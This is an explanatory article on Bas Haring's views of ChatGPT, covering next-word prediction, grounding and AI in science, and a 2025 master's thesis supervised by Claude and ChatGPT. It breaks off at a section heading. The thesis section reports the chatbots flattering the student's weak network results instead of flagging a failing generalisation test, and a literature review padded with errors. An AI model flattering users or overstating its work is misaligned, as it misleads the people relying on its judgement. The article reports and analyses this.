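# Bas Haring on ChatGPT and generative AI

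## Who Bas Haring is and how he explains AI

Bas Haring (born 1968) is a Dutch writer, television presenter and professor who explains science and philosophy to people outside the university. He trained in artificial intelligence (AI) and has held the chair in public understanding of science at Leiden University since 2007. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, journalists began asking him what the program does, whether people should fear it and how much of their work students may let it do. His answers are mostly relaxed. He sees nothing magical in ChatGPT and thinks banning it at universities is foolish. In 2025 he stepped aside as a master's student's thesis supervisor so that chatbots could guide the student instead.

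Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is a program that people converse with by typing in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from the company Anthropic, are chatbots built on large language models.

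### From AI student to explainer

Haring began studying AI in 1988, as one of the first students of the subject in the Netherlands, according to *‘You’re basically stupid if you don’t use ChatGPT’*, a September 2025 interview in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Erasmus Magazine*. He recalled that it "was still a very speculative field" and that what AI can do today seemed impossible. AI then came under philosophy, so people started calling him a philosopher. He called himself a "folk philosopher" in *Bas Haring on AI, science and philosophy*, a September 2022 interview for TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation. In *Bas Haring* (2023), an interview for a food-industry trade magazine, he told Witte that he preferred "professor of understanding".

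Haring took his doctorate at Utrecht University in 1997, with a dissertation on image segmentation, the task of getting a computer to divide a picture into regions that belong together. Some biographies call the doctorate computer science and others AI, and the subject fits either. He learned how computer scientists think about intelligence, but some twenty years before anyone built a large language model, and he has since made his name by explaining. He speaks about ChatGPT with the authority of a well-trained explainer rather than that of someone who builds such models or runs experiments on them.

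Computers also led him back to evolution, a childhood interest. While working on his doctorate, he came across programs that solve a problem by imitating natural selection. Such a program makes a batch of random candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best, copies those with small random changes and repeats the process. He told TNO that typing one out himself made him realise how simple the procedure in nature is. He concluded that people assume there is an intention behind things, when often there is only a mechanism whose results look intended.

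That became *Cheese and the Theory of Evolution* (2001), a children's book that was translated into ten languages and won the Gouden Uil, a Flemish literary prize, in the category for young readers. Haring connects the book with his work on AI. He told Witte that it makes him nervous when people misunderstand evolution and then form wrong opinions about it, and that he has "the same feeling now about artificial intelligence". He also explains the two subjects in a similar way, describing a simple process that produces something impressive and warning his audience not to add anything mysterious to it.

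He later wrote books on what makes a life successful and why cola costs more than milk, and worked on television programmes such as *Proefkonijnen* ("Guinea Pigs"). He also founded Leiden's master's programme in Media Technology, which the student in the 2025 experiment came from. According to *Bas Haring* (2018), a profile by the lecture agency Speakers Academy, he won the Duidelijketaalprijs, a Dutch prize for plain language, in 2016 for explaining scientific topics to a general audience.

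At Leiden he teaches a course called "AI & Ethics", which van der Klok mentions in *ChatGPT is here to stay* (2024), an article in the university paper *Mare*. He was already preparing a course on the subject in 2022, and gave TNO his reason: the computer scientists who make AI get very little training in ethics, although they share responsibility for its effects with whoever selects the data. His example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If someone feeds a system people's nationalities, Haring argued, it will find links between nationality and whatever the system is looking for, so those data should stay out. (Leaving them out is often not enough, since a postcode or a place of birth can carry much of the same information.)

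### Taking the magic out

Haring told TNO that his approach is "to build up very simply and calmly". His explanation of AI starts with the computer itself. It looks like a magical device, so he has his readers mentally assemble one from very simple electronic circuits. By the end it has become "a bit less magical", and they begin to see how it can do certain things.

In the textbook version of this construction, a lamp that is on stands for 1 and a lamp that is off stands for 0. Two switches wired one after the other light a lamp only when both are on, while two wired side by side light it when either is on. Combinations of these circuits can add. Adding two binary digits takes two lamps. The first lights when exactly one of the digits is 1 and gives the digit to write down. The second lights when both are 1 and gives the digit to carry, since one plus one is written 10 in binary. A slightly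 larger circuit also takes in the digit carried from the previous column, and a row of those circuits adds long numbers. A circuit can also serve as memory if its output runs back into its own input. The lamp then stays on after someone lets go of the switch, so the circuit has stored a 1.

Everything a chatbot does comes down to an enormous number of steps like these. This explanation works well to dispel awe, but it doesn't fully explain ChatGPT, because someone who knows how the circuits add still doesn't know why the program gave one answer and not another. A patient reader can follow a route planner's rules upwards from the circuits because a programmer wrote them down, but nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model picks its words. Training gradually adjusted billions of numbers until the predictions improved, and researchers are still working out what those numbers do. Evolution,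 Haring's other subject, is a better guide here, because it is also a simple procedure that someone can grasp in an afternoon, yet biologists spend whole careers trying to understand what it produces.

He also believes in learning by trying things out. He told Witte that reading a cookbook makes little sense without cooking, and that the same holds for AI. He had bought himself an expensive programmable Lego set of the kind that schools use, because he believes that people who learn to build simple things with a computer start to see the process differently. He thinks young people should play with computers and code instead of only thinking about them. In his 2014 book *Doe dit vooral thuis* ("Do This Especially at Home"), he encourages readers to investigate scientific questions for themselves.

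He treats chatbots this way as well. He told Erasmus Magazine that when he writes a text, he asks an AI tool whether he could phrase something differently, what the counterarguments are and what he has overlooked, and that it always gives him interesting ideas. The thesis experiment tried this on a larger scale. It let those involved find out "fairly quickly" where the possibilities and impossibilities of AI probably lie, according to Haring (2025) in *First student fully supervised by AI*. But while people learn how a Lego robot works by building and programming it, someone who uses ChatGPT every day learns how it behaves, including where it helps and where it makes mistakes, and may still have no idea what goes on inside. Haring's faith in experience is therefore justified for learning what to use a chatbot for, but experience helps much less with understanding what a chatbot is.

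Haring wants to clarify what people are talking about when they discuss AI and leave the conclusion to them. "Understand it first before you form an opinion," he told TNO. *Bas Haring*, a page from another lecture agency, Sprekershuys, quotes him as wanting "to make people think for themselves".

He does state his own conclusions, however. He calls himself very optimistic about technology, and he told Witte that he finds the artificial neither scary nor inferior to the natural, which in that interview led him to praise food made entirely in factories. He also puts his conclusions in the titles of his books, such as *Why biodiversity loss is not a disaster* (2020) and his book on AI, *Artificial Intelligence isn't Scary* (2022).

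The verdict does not follow from the explanation, because someone may understand a system completely and still have good grounds to fear it. The systems behind the benefits scandal, Haring's own example, were not mysterious, yet they did great harm. His method can remove the fear that comes from not knowing what a machine is, but it takes other arguments to address the fear of what people will do with it, or of what it will do when they rely on it. He knows this, judging by the ethics course and his remarks to Witte, in which he called the growing power of a few large technology companies alarming.

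### The book that came just before ChatGPT

Singel Uitgeverijen published *Kunstmatige intelligentie is niet eng*, the Dutch original of the AI book, on 10 November 2022, according to the Belgian bookseller Acco. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty days later, on 30 November. Maus Bullhorst drew the colour illustrations. The publisher says the book is for young and adult readers, explains what AI is, and raises several questions: whether algorithms will run people's lives, how it would feel to live among devices smarter than humans, and whether such machines would be really smart or "nep slim" (fake smart).

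Letterenfonds' *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Scary* gives the fullest outline of the book's contents. The Letterenfonds, the Dutch Foundation for Literature, promotes Dutch books abroad, so its summary is a better guide to the book's contents than to its quality. It recommends the book from the age of ten. Haring starts with lights that go on and off, and shows how to do sums with them and even make a memory. He then turns to problems such as finding the shortest route from A to B, which people do fairly easily, and finding the best next move in a game of chess, which is much harder. After that he asks whether a computer can learn, whether one that learns can also think for itself, and whether a self-driving car is guilty when it hits someone. His examples lead to the view that computers can do a great deal and are not about to take over the world.

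The book's discussion of whether computers can think leads into philosophy through a remark by Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who devised a famous method for finding shortest routes in the 1950s. Dijkstra held that asking whether a computer can think is about as interesting as asking whether a submarine can swim. A submarine moves through the water, and whether to call that swimming is a question about the word. According to Witte, Haring ends the book with a similar point, that people are good at some things and bad at others, and so are computers and robots.

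The method determines the order of the chapters, and it also creates a weakness. The chapters move from lamps to sums to chess, with each new ability growing out of a simpler one, which prepares the reader to accept learning as one more step of the same kind. It may be, but it is also the step at which the programmer stops writing the rules, and every later argument about ChatGPT depends on it.

When Witte asked whether ChatGPT had changed his mind about AI not being scary, Haring said it definitely had not, since the book already discusses the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. He can fairly claim to have covered the principle. But the book, the only one in which he sets out his view of AI at length, contains nothing about the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people soon began to use, or about how they would affect schools and universities. He discusses those subjects only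 in later remarks.

### What he has said since November 2022

These are the dated ones:

- 16 October 2023, *Vakblad Voedingsindustrie*, a trade magazine for people in the food industry. Witte's interview ranges the widest, from how ChatGPT works to jobs, monopolies and European regulation. It appeared a few weeks before Haring was to speak at an event for the same industry.
- 9 March 2024, *Mare*, for Leiden's students and staff. Van der Klok quotes only a few sentences from him, in an article about how slowly the university was responding to ChatGPT. One of them calls it "very foolish" not to allow the program.
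- August 2025, with an update on 2 September, the university's website for students. Leiden University's *Experiment* (2025) reports on the thesis experiment and gives Haring's comments beside those of the student and of the chair of the Board of Examiners.
- September 2025, Erasmus Magazine, for students and staff in Rotterdam. This is his longest interview about education, and the one in which he defends "outsourcing part of the thinking" to AI.
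- 25 September 2025, Media and Learning, a European website for people who work with media in education. Here Haring tells the story of the experiment himself and lists six lessons from it.

Only the last item is his own text. In the others, a journalist or an editor chose what to keep, which can shift the meaning. For example, the headline in Erasmus Magazine turns a remark about students' good sense into an insult to people who don't use ChatGPT. In the headline, he calls those people "basically stupid". In the interview, he says "almost stupid" while explaining why students use a tool that is available around the clock, just after saying that students are not stupid.

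The record is thin and lopsided. Three of the five items date from August and September 2025 and start from one experiment with one student, so they contain much more about thesis supervision than about how his view of the technology developed in the year and a half after *Mare* quoted him. The record is also certainly incomplete. Haring mentions that Dutch newspapers and other media reported on the experiment, usually positively and sometimes negatively, and he lectures often. Speakers Academy offers him as a speaker on whether robots will make people redundant, and the University of Amsterdam's *Ai & Your Career by Bas Haring* announces a talk for its students, but neither page describes what he says in his talks.

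Haring's remarks with known dates all come from 2025 or earlier. His recorded opinions of ChatGPT therefore concern the systems of that period and may not reflect what he thinks now. He described some of the shortcomings as limits of the systems at the time.

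## What ChatGPT does and whether it understands

When Witte asked about ChatGPT in October 2023, Haring compared it to a phone keyboard, which will probably suggest "home" after someone types "Honey, I'm on my way to...". He called ChatGPT "just an extension of that", a bigger calculating tool with far more data that finds patterns in text and responds to what came before, and added, "That's all there is to it."

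This describes quite well how ChatGPT produces text. It is a worse description of what happens inside the program before each word appears, and an even worse one of what the program can do.

### One word at a time

A language model takes the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. For Haring's sentence, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Probability |
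|---|---|
| home | 62% |
| work | 15% |
| the | 9% |
| see | 2% |
| all other words together | 12% |

The program then picks one. If it always took the likeliest word, it would write "home" every time. Chatbots usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one time in seven this one would write "work". Suppose it draws "the". It adds "the" to the sentence and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text, where "station" and "airport" may now lead the list. As Daelemans (2023), in *ChatGPT*, explains, this feeding back of its own output helps to make the text consistent, and also makes the model stubborn: once it is on the wrong track, it tends to stay there. (Real models work with pieces of words called tokens, about 100 of them for every 75 words.)

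The probabilities come from training. Daelemans uses a Dutch sentence that begins "Het volstaat" ("It suffices"). Given "Het", the network has to predict the next word. It might give "is" 10% and the correct word, "volstaat", only 0.5%. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that "volstaat" becomes likelier in similar contexts. The usual measure of the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word. The error is 5.3 at 0.5%, 0.48 at 62% and zero at 100%. Training reduces the average error over an enormous number of examples, which nobody has to label because any text already contains its own next words. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion connection strengths and was trained on some 500 billion words, whereas a ten-year-old has heard at most 100 million.

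A phone keyboard does something similar on a small scale, but a simple one uses the last few words, while a language model can use a word from pages back. Onze Taal's *Overstelpen computers ons straks met onzin?* (2023) illustrates this with the English word "match", which Dutch translates with one word for a game and another for the stick that lights a cigarette. In "The players are enjoying the match", the word "players" indicates that it means a game, while in a sentence about a desperate smoker, "smoker" indicates the other meaning. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each earlier word matters for the current one and weighs its information accordingly.

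Predicting well also takes more than the word "just" suggests. Daelemans asks how a model could complete a text which says that Belgian energy prices fell considerably in 2023 and that the purchasing power of the Flemish has sharply... To reliably choose the right word, "increased", a model needs something that functions as knowledge that the Flemish live in Belgium and that purchasing power rises when energy prices fall. The model picked this up because doing so reduced its prediction errors.

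### What a phone keyboard doesn't have

After this training, OpenAI had a program that completed texts but did not yet answer questions. Daelemans describes how the company then trained it further on people's judgments of its output. In the standard version, people compare several answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot's connections to make high-scoring answers more likely. This makes the chatbot follow instructions and keep a civil tone. It can also encourage sycophancy, because people often prefer to hear that they are right.

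Companies later added training on reasoning tasks, starting publicly with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, almost a year after Haring made his comparison. The model gets a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a computer can check. It writes out many attempts, and training makes the steps of the successful ones more probable, so nobody has to show it the right steps. With enough training, the model learns to try an approach, identify a mistake and start again.

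After all this training, a chatbot still produces one word after another, so Haring's description of the output is still correct, but the probabilities mean something different. In the first round of training, 62% for "home" is an estimate of how often people would write "home" there. After the later rounds, a word can get a high probability because it tends to lead to an answer that people like or that passes the check.

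In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer Anthropic, while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Activity corresponding to "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that only ever looked one word ahead would start the second line without a rhyme in mind and look for one at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is stronger evidence than the observation alone, because it shows that the early activity helped to shape the line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as evidence against the idea that chatbots are merely sophisticated autocomplete.

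This evidence came from one couplet, though. Researchers who made this complaint in a project description on Manifund, a funding site, then tested many models with simpler methods. They reported in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that they too could change the coming rhyme by altering the model's internal state in advance. That makes planning ahead, if only over a line of verse, look like a common result of training on next words. The Anthropic researchers also found that Claude used similar internal circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, picked this out as a sign of generalisation. A program that had merely memorised which words follow which would be unlikely to use similar circuits for French and Chinese.

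None of this is magic. The researchers could find "rabbit" because it was there in the numbers. But nobody knew enough in 2023 or 2025 to say "that's all there is to it". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### A sip of water

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Haring told TNO that physical sensations define his understanding of water, such as the feeling of it flowing through his mouth when he takes a sip. He said a computer has far fewer of these sensations, so a robot "will always understand water in a different way to how we do".

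A well-known argument behind this is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, and the learner never gets from the symbols to anything in the world. A person who has drunk water can connect the word "water" to the thing itself, but a model that has seen only text cannot make that connection for any word, however much text it is given. Boom's *ChatGPT, een nieuwe wijk in onze oude stad* likens ChatGPT's way of learning to empiricism, the view that knowledge comes primarily from experience. Haring could answer that reading about water gives very little experience of it.

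The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. Asking the machine whether it understands doesn't help either. At the start of *ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?* (Slaats, 2023), ChatGPT replies, "Yes, I understand what you are saying," but a program that has learned from human conversation would write that sentence whether or not it was true.

The best reply accepts that something is missing but denies that understanding consists of it. People understand many things they have never felt. No physicist has touched an electron, and people who were born blind can know that ripe tomatoes are red, how red differs from orange and why a traffic light uses it. Even drinking water doesn't teach anyone that ice floats because it is less dense, or that a burst pipe upstairs will stain the ceiling below. A teacher checks whether a pupil understands something by asking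 for an explanation, then changing the case a little and seeing whether the pupil copes. Text contains much of what the pupil needs for that, because people with bodies wrote it. Harnad's dictionary is a poor stand-in for a library of recipes, flood reports and plumbing manuals, whose words are connected in so many ways that there are few ways to match them to the world.

A defender of Haring can fairly say that a text-only model has only one of the two sides it would need to fit together. Many chatbots now also take in images and sound, and robots can have sensors, but neither chatbots nor robots get thirsty.

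Haring's claim that the machine's understanding is *different* holds as he put it, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine will reason badly about water. One of Witte's examples shows how easily people confuse different understanding with bad reasoning. A recipe app in New Zealand recommended a mixture that produces chlorine gas. The app failed to use information it could have got from text. Warnings against mixing cleaning products are all over the internet, and most people know the danger from a label, so the mistake can't simply be blamed on the app's lack of a nose and lungs.

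### Gravity and the story behind it

In the TNO interview, Haring also distinguished patterns from theories. AI might have discovered the relationship in gravity faster than people did, he said, but it "isn't going to discover the story behind it". He added that such systems can't discover theories or formulate causal relationships.

The history of gravity shows what he may have had in mind. Johannes Kepler found a pattern in the planets' movements. The square of a planet's year, *T*², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, *r*³. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Substituting *k r*³ for *T*², where *k* is a constant, gives 4π²/(*k r*²), so the pull weakens with the square of the distance. Isaac Newton went further and proposed that the same pull makes an apple fall. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as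 the apple, so its acceleration should be about 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the apple's, and it is. But Newton refused to guess what gravity was. Albert Einstein provided the story behind it in 1915, when he explained that mass bends space and time. If that is what Haring means by a story, Newton didn't find it either.

Machines had already done the part that Haring conceded they could do. BBC Science Focus reports that in 2009 a program at Cornell University derived Newton's second law from data on a swinging pendulum. Later work supports his doubts about the rest. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers at the two universities trained a model to predict orbits. The model could predict where a planet would be, but tests showed that it hadn't learned anything like Newton's law. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve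 an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

That model knew only orbits, however, and chatbots do better. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, so that they can't remember the answer. In some worlds gravity falls off at an unfamiliar rate, and in others invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The model chooses experiments, sees how the objects move, then explains the physics in words and writes a program for the law. The best of eleven models passed half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, which is close to what Haring calls the story. But half is a lot for systems that supposedly can't discover theories, and the test dates from May 2026, before the strongest current models.

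His remark about causes applies best to a program that only receives data. A barometer falls before a storm, and nobody can tell from the readings alone that the fall doesn't cause the storm. People have this problem too, but they can test the idea by pushing the needle down and seeing whether it rains. A model that chooses its own experiments can do the same.

### Proving theorems and explaining nature

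AI's most impressive achievements since Haring's interview are in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI-made solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Both concern linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of products from a limited stock of ingredients. The limits enclose a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method, the classic way to find it, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

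The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the shortest such walk between any two corners of a shape never exceeds a fixed polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions. The AI proved this false by constructing shapes whose corners lie further apart than any polynomial allows. Kalai, who wrote *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), had led an open online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the question. The other result is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, believed the disproof without reading it because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. She also thinks the disproof matters little in practice, because the smallest shape that disproves the conjecture has 10 to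 the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real software uses tricks that the conjecture ignores.

This is much more than finding patterns in data, but it doesn't refute what Haring said about gravity. A proof begins with axioms, and Lean can check it without observations of the world, but a theory of nature can be mathematically flawless and still be false. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both consistent, and Mercury's orbit helped decide between them. It turns 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts.

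An example of each appeared that same month. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports on the mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations behind Lean certified it within a day. Five days after the proof came out, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still arguing about it. Lean could confirm that the proposal's equations follow from the assumptions, but not that they describe nature correctly.

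*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains why this step might be especially hard for a language model, and the explanation connects Haring's examples of gravity and the sip of water. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that AI has mastered induction, which generalises from many cases, and is quickly mastering deduction, which derives consequences from premises. But he says it lacks abduction, the invention of a new explanation for something surprising. Einstein had hardly any data to generalise from, since Mercury was the only known anomaly. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached his premises by imagining physical sensations, and that a language model has none to imagine.

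But Einstein never fell down a lift shaft either. He reasoned about what someone in a falling lift would notice, which a few sentences can describe. One discovery is also weak evidence for Zahavy's conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a jump. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives him some support. A language model had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein's did when he discarded the ether. It was right 87% of the time when it could recognise the episode, but only 48% when the researchers disguised the names. Guessing would give 50%. However, the model was fairly small, and there were only 60 trials per condition.

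Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) explains that developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test wouldn't work on today's best models because their training data already includes Einstein's work.

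Some people have therefore built models out of old texts. Michael Hla trained one on writing from before 1900 and gave it the results of experiments that later led to quantum physics. Zhang reports that it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is remarkably close to the quantum account, but that it mostly failed and imitated the sound of old physics. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Keeping later knowledge out was difficult because old documents often carry wrong dates, and Zhang notes that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. These failures are weak evidence about the best systems, because the old-text models are far smaller and there is much less text from before 1911 than a modern model is trained on.

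The 1911 cutoff is also a problem, because Einstein had his idea about falling observers in 1907 and published a paper in 1911 arguing that gravity bends light. A system with everything up to 1911 would already have a good part of the jump and would mainly have to supply the mathematics, where AI is now strongest. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a breakthrough that the developers don't know in advance. That would be fairer, and the committee could pick a case in which nobody had yet written down the decisive idea.

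Asked in 2022 how smart AI could get, Haring declined to name a limit, because "every limit that's specified always becomes obsolete". A few minutes later, he did name two limits, on theories and on causes. The invented worlds show that neither still holds in the general form he gave it. The limit on theories has held up better for the real world, since no AI has yet produced an explanation of nature comparable to general relativity.

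### "Nothing magical" and "simply does it better"

In 2025 Haring sounded more impressed. He told Erasmus Magazine that the internet had made knowledge available everywhere and that the same was now happening with thinking. He asked whether people should keep doing all their own thinking or hand part of it to the computer, "because it simply does it better". In asking this, he assumed that the computer does some thinking better than people, though he did not claim that computers think better in general.

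This is consistent with "nothing magical", which is about how the machine works. A pocket calculator isn't magical either, but it is better than anyone at long division. Haring had expressed the idea before. In 2023 he told Witte that for any cognitive task, such as planning or designing, people should ask whether a machine might do it better. A year earlier he had praised recipes from IBM's Watson program that no chef would have thought of, and concluded that people don't come up with very many ideas, "but that such a device does".

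The other half of his 2023 answer is harder to defend. He said that ChatGPT and the phone keyboard were "essentially the same", but by 2025 he was asking AI what counterarguments an essay had overlooked, which nobody would ask a phone keyboard. Either the resemblance is only in the form of the output, or the differences in scale and training matter more than "just an extension" suggests. Evolution, which Haring explained in a children's book, also produces organisms very different from their distant ancestors.

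## The thesis supervised by ChatGPT and Claude

In the spring of 2025 Haring let chatbots take over his job of supervising a student, Yunshan Cai, known as Alicia, who was starting her graduation project in Media Technology. Her thesis, *Supervised by the Machine* (Cai, 2025), lists Haring as her first supervisor and "Claude and ChatGPT" as her second. She describes what the chatbots did task by task, and the published PDF still has Haring's comments in the margins. The chatbots helped her most with code, literature searches and English. They were weak on method and deadlines, and weakest at criticism.

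### How Haring handed over the job

Cai has bitten her nails for as long as she can remember, and she first wanted to build a wearable device to detect it. Then she found that researchers at the MIT Media Lab had already made one. Haring gave her two weeks to think of something else, and she came back with ten ideas she had developed with ChatGPT. One, a study of whether nail biting spreads from person to person, came entirely from the program, and she and Haring both seriously considered it.

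Haring had never seen a student make so much progress so quickly, and he began to doubt how much he was adding. He listed a supervisor's usual tasks, concluded that AI could do a good part of them, and suggested that it take over Cai's supervision entirely. She would build a program that recognises bitten nails in photographs, with AI as her supervisor, and study what that was like.

After several meetings about the aims and general method, Haring stopped guiding the content on 13 April. Cai kept a logbook in a shared folder, and Haring read it so he could step in if something went badly wrong. They used WhatsApp for administrative matters, and either of them could end the experiment at any time. Haring also paid for her to meet other people, since writing a thesis can be lonely. Leiden University mentions a weekly lunch with a fellow student or lecturer, and reports that the Board of Examiners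 had to approve the experiment before it started.

The description in Haring's article, "fully supervised by AI", is therefore too strong. He also calls Cai the first student ever to graduate this way, while the university reports only that he and Cai believed it was a first for the Netherlands.

Cai used a framework by the education researcher Anne Lee to decide what counts as supervision. It divides a supervisor's work into practical management, introducing the student to the discipline, encouraging critical thinking, helping the student become independent, and building a good relationship. Cai split practical management into seven tasks and merged the last two parts into "emotional support". She left out the introduction to the discipline because a chatbot can't bring a student into a community of researchers, and she admits that leaving it out may make AI look better than it is. Haring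 apologised in the margin, apparently because Cai had missed this introduction, and added that she hadn't missed much because he wasn't particularly good at it.

Cai used a separate chat for each task. She had planned to use both chatbots for everything, but she came to prefer Claude and did most of the work with Claude Sonnet 4. She used ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, mainly for rehearsing her defence and for emotional support.

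### Good at code, bad at deadlines

Cai had no experience with deep learning (training networks with many layers) or with getting computers to interpret images. Claude wrote code for her, found errors and explained concepts, and she ended up with a working program. "One can doubt if this is really supervision," commented Haring, who added that he couldn't do such things himself because his programming skills were out of date. He has a point, since many supervisors never touch a student's code. Some of the chatbots' best work therefore added to what Haring would have done, and is weak evidence of whether they could replace him.

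The results of the literature research depended on what Cai asked for. When she asked for a complete review, Claude reported gathering 394 sources and wrote 2,700 words. The text looked well organised, but it cited one academic's personal website seven times, contained small factual errors and left some claims without a source. Claude found recent studies she might otherwise have missed when she asked for research on a specific question, and it nearly always gave the right authors and titles.

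The chatbots also corrected her English and formatted her references. ChatGPT's voice mode let her practise her defence as often as she liked. One good question it generated was how she would deal with bias in judging her own supervision. She found the sessions artificial and the responses predictable, but appreciated that nobody was judging her. Haring remarked that ChatGPT being "just a machine" was an advantage here, unlike with time management.

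In May, Cai and Claude had drawn up a schedule for the period up to her defence on 20 August and agreed that she would report every Tuesday, but she stopped after a few weeks. The logbook worked better, although she updated it only about every two weeks and Haring didn't discuss her progress with her. Knowing that he was reading it put enough pressure on her to keep going. Haring had meant the logbook as a safety net, but it ended up providing some of the supervision, so she didn't finish on time thanks to AI alone.

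Claude also helped with details of the method, for example by flagging that her list of tasks lacked guidance on the literature review. But it couldn't produce a sound framework for dividing up supervision and judging each part. Haring's comments give an idea of what she missed. When he read that she had used AI to classify her chats, he asked whether AI had suggested this too, and said he could imagine very different approaches, such as an informal report of her experiences. Later he called the analysis "very nicely done" and wrote, "I'd never suggest a method like this to you." Most of his comments are praise, so chatbots aren't alone in encouraging students. He also asked what the method was for, but the thesis was already finished by then.

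### Praise for a network that didn't work

Cai's clearest example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise users it should correct, comes from the nail-biting program. She could build it in two ways. With image segmentation, a network outlines the parts of the nail, and fixed rules then decide from their shapes whether someone has bitten it. Alternatively, a network can learn directly from photographs labelled "bitten" or "not bitten". As a beginner, Cai couldn't judge which was feasible. The chatbots supported both and quickly supplied code without estimating how long each would take, so she tried both.

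A common score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient, 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|), where *A* is the set of pixels inside the network's outline and *B* the set inside the outline a person drew. It is 1 if the two sets match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. Cai's better network for pictures from the internet scored 0.86, and the AI was very positive about such early results. She then tried the network on photographs from the research collection 11k Hands, and the score fell to about 0.30. At that score, two outlines of 1,000 pixels each share about 300 pixels, instead of 860.

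Cai had thought of this test herself. The AI had neither recommended it nor warned her that a network trained on only a hundred pictures might fail on pictures from elsewhere. She abandoned segmentation, partly for this reason and partly because drawing the outlines by hand took so long. Haring, whose own dissertation was on segmentation, would probably have asked early on how the network did on other pictures.

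Cai attributes the lack of criticism to the chatbots' training on people's judgments. They corrected her when she got a technical concept wrong, but rarely disagreed with her plans. This fits sycophancy, since people are more likely to mind hearing that their plan is bad than having a definition corrected. But the chatbots may also have missed the problem. A simple check would have been to show the same results to a fresh chat as a stranger's work and ask what was wrong with them. If that chat had asked for a test on other pictures, ignorance would probably not explain the praise. The difference matters for students, because asking a chatbot to be critical helps only if it can identify the problem.

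The second approach went better, though it's hard to say how much better. The first version was trained on 100 pictures from 11k Hands and was right 73.3% of the time on the validation set, the pictures Cai had set aside to check it. It classified no nails as bitten and reached that score only because most of them were healthy. She then added pictures from the internet, which brought the total to 367, and tried different settings. In the best run, accuracy was 89.7%, up from 79.4% before she adjusted the settings. Of the nails the program classified as bitten, 93.3% were bitten, and it found 84.8% of all the bitten nails.

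These percentages match 61 correct answers out of 68, with two false alarms and five missed nails, so the whole improvement comes to only seven pictures. (Cai puts the size of the validation set at 72, but no whole number out of 72 gives 89.7%.) She also chose the best of many runs on the same pictures, which favours lucky runs, and she couldn't reliably repeat the result. Elsewhere, that table of results contains a small mistake of the kind supervisors look for when they read drafts. Precision and recall are both 78.79% but the F1 score is 76.47%, which is impossible because F1 is a kind of average of the two.

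A bigger problem is that Cai didn't test the final program on pictures from a third source, although a similar test had revealed problems with the segmentation network. She had added the internet pictures because 11k Hands contained too few bitten nails. If most of the bitten nails came from the internet and most of the healthy ones from 11k Hands, the program could score well just by telling the two sources apart. Cai acknowledges that she had no outside test, labelled all the pictures herself and ran each setting only once. She calls her figures indicative and thinks a human expert would have insisted on stricter standards.

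### Counting what the chatbots said

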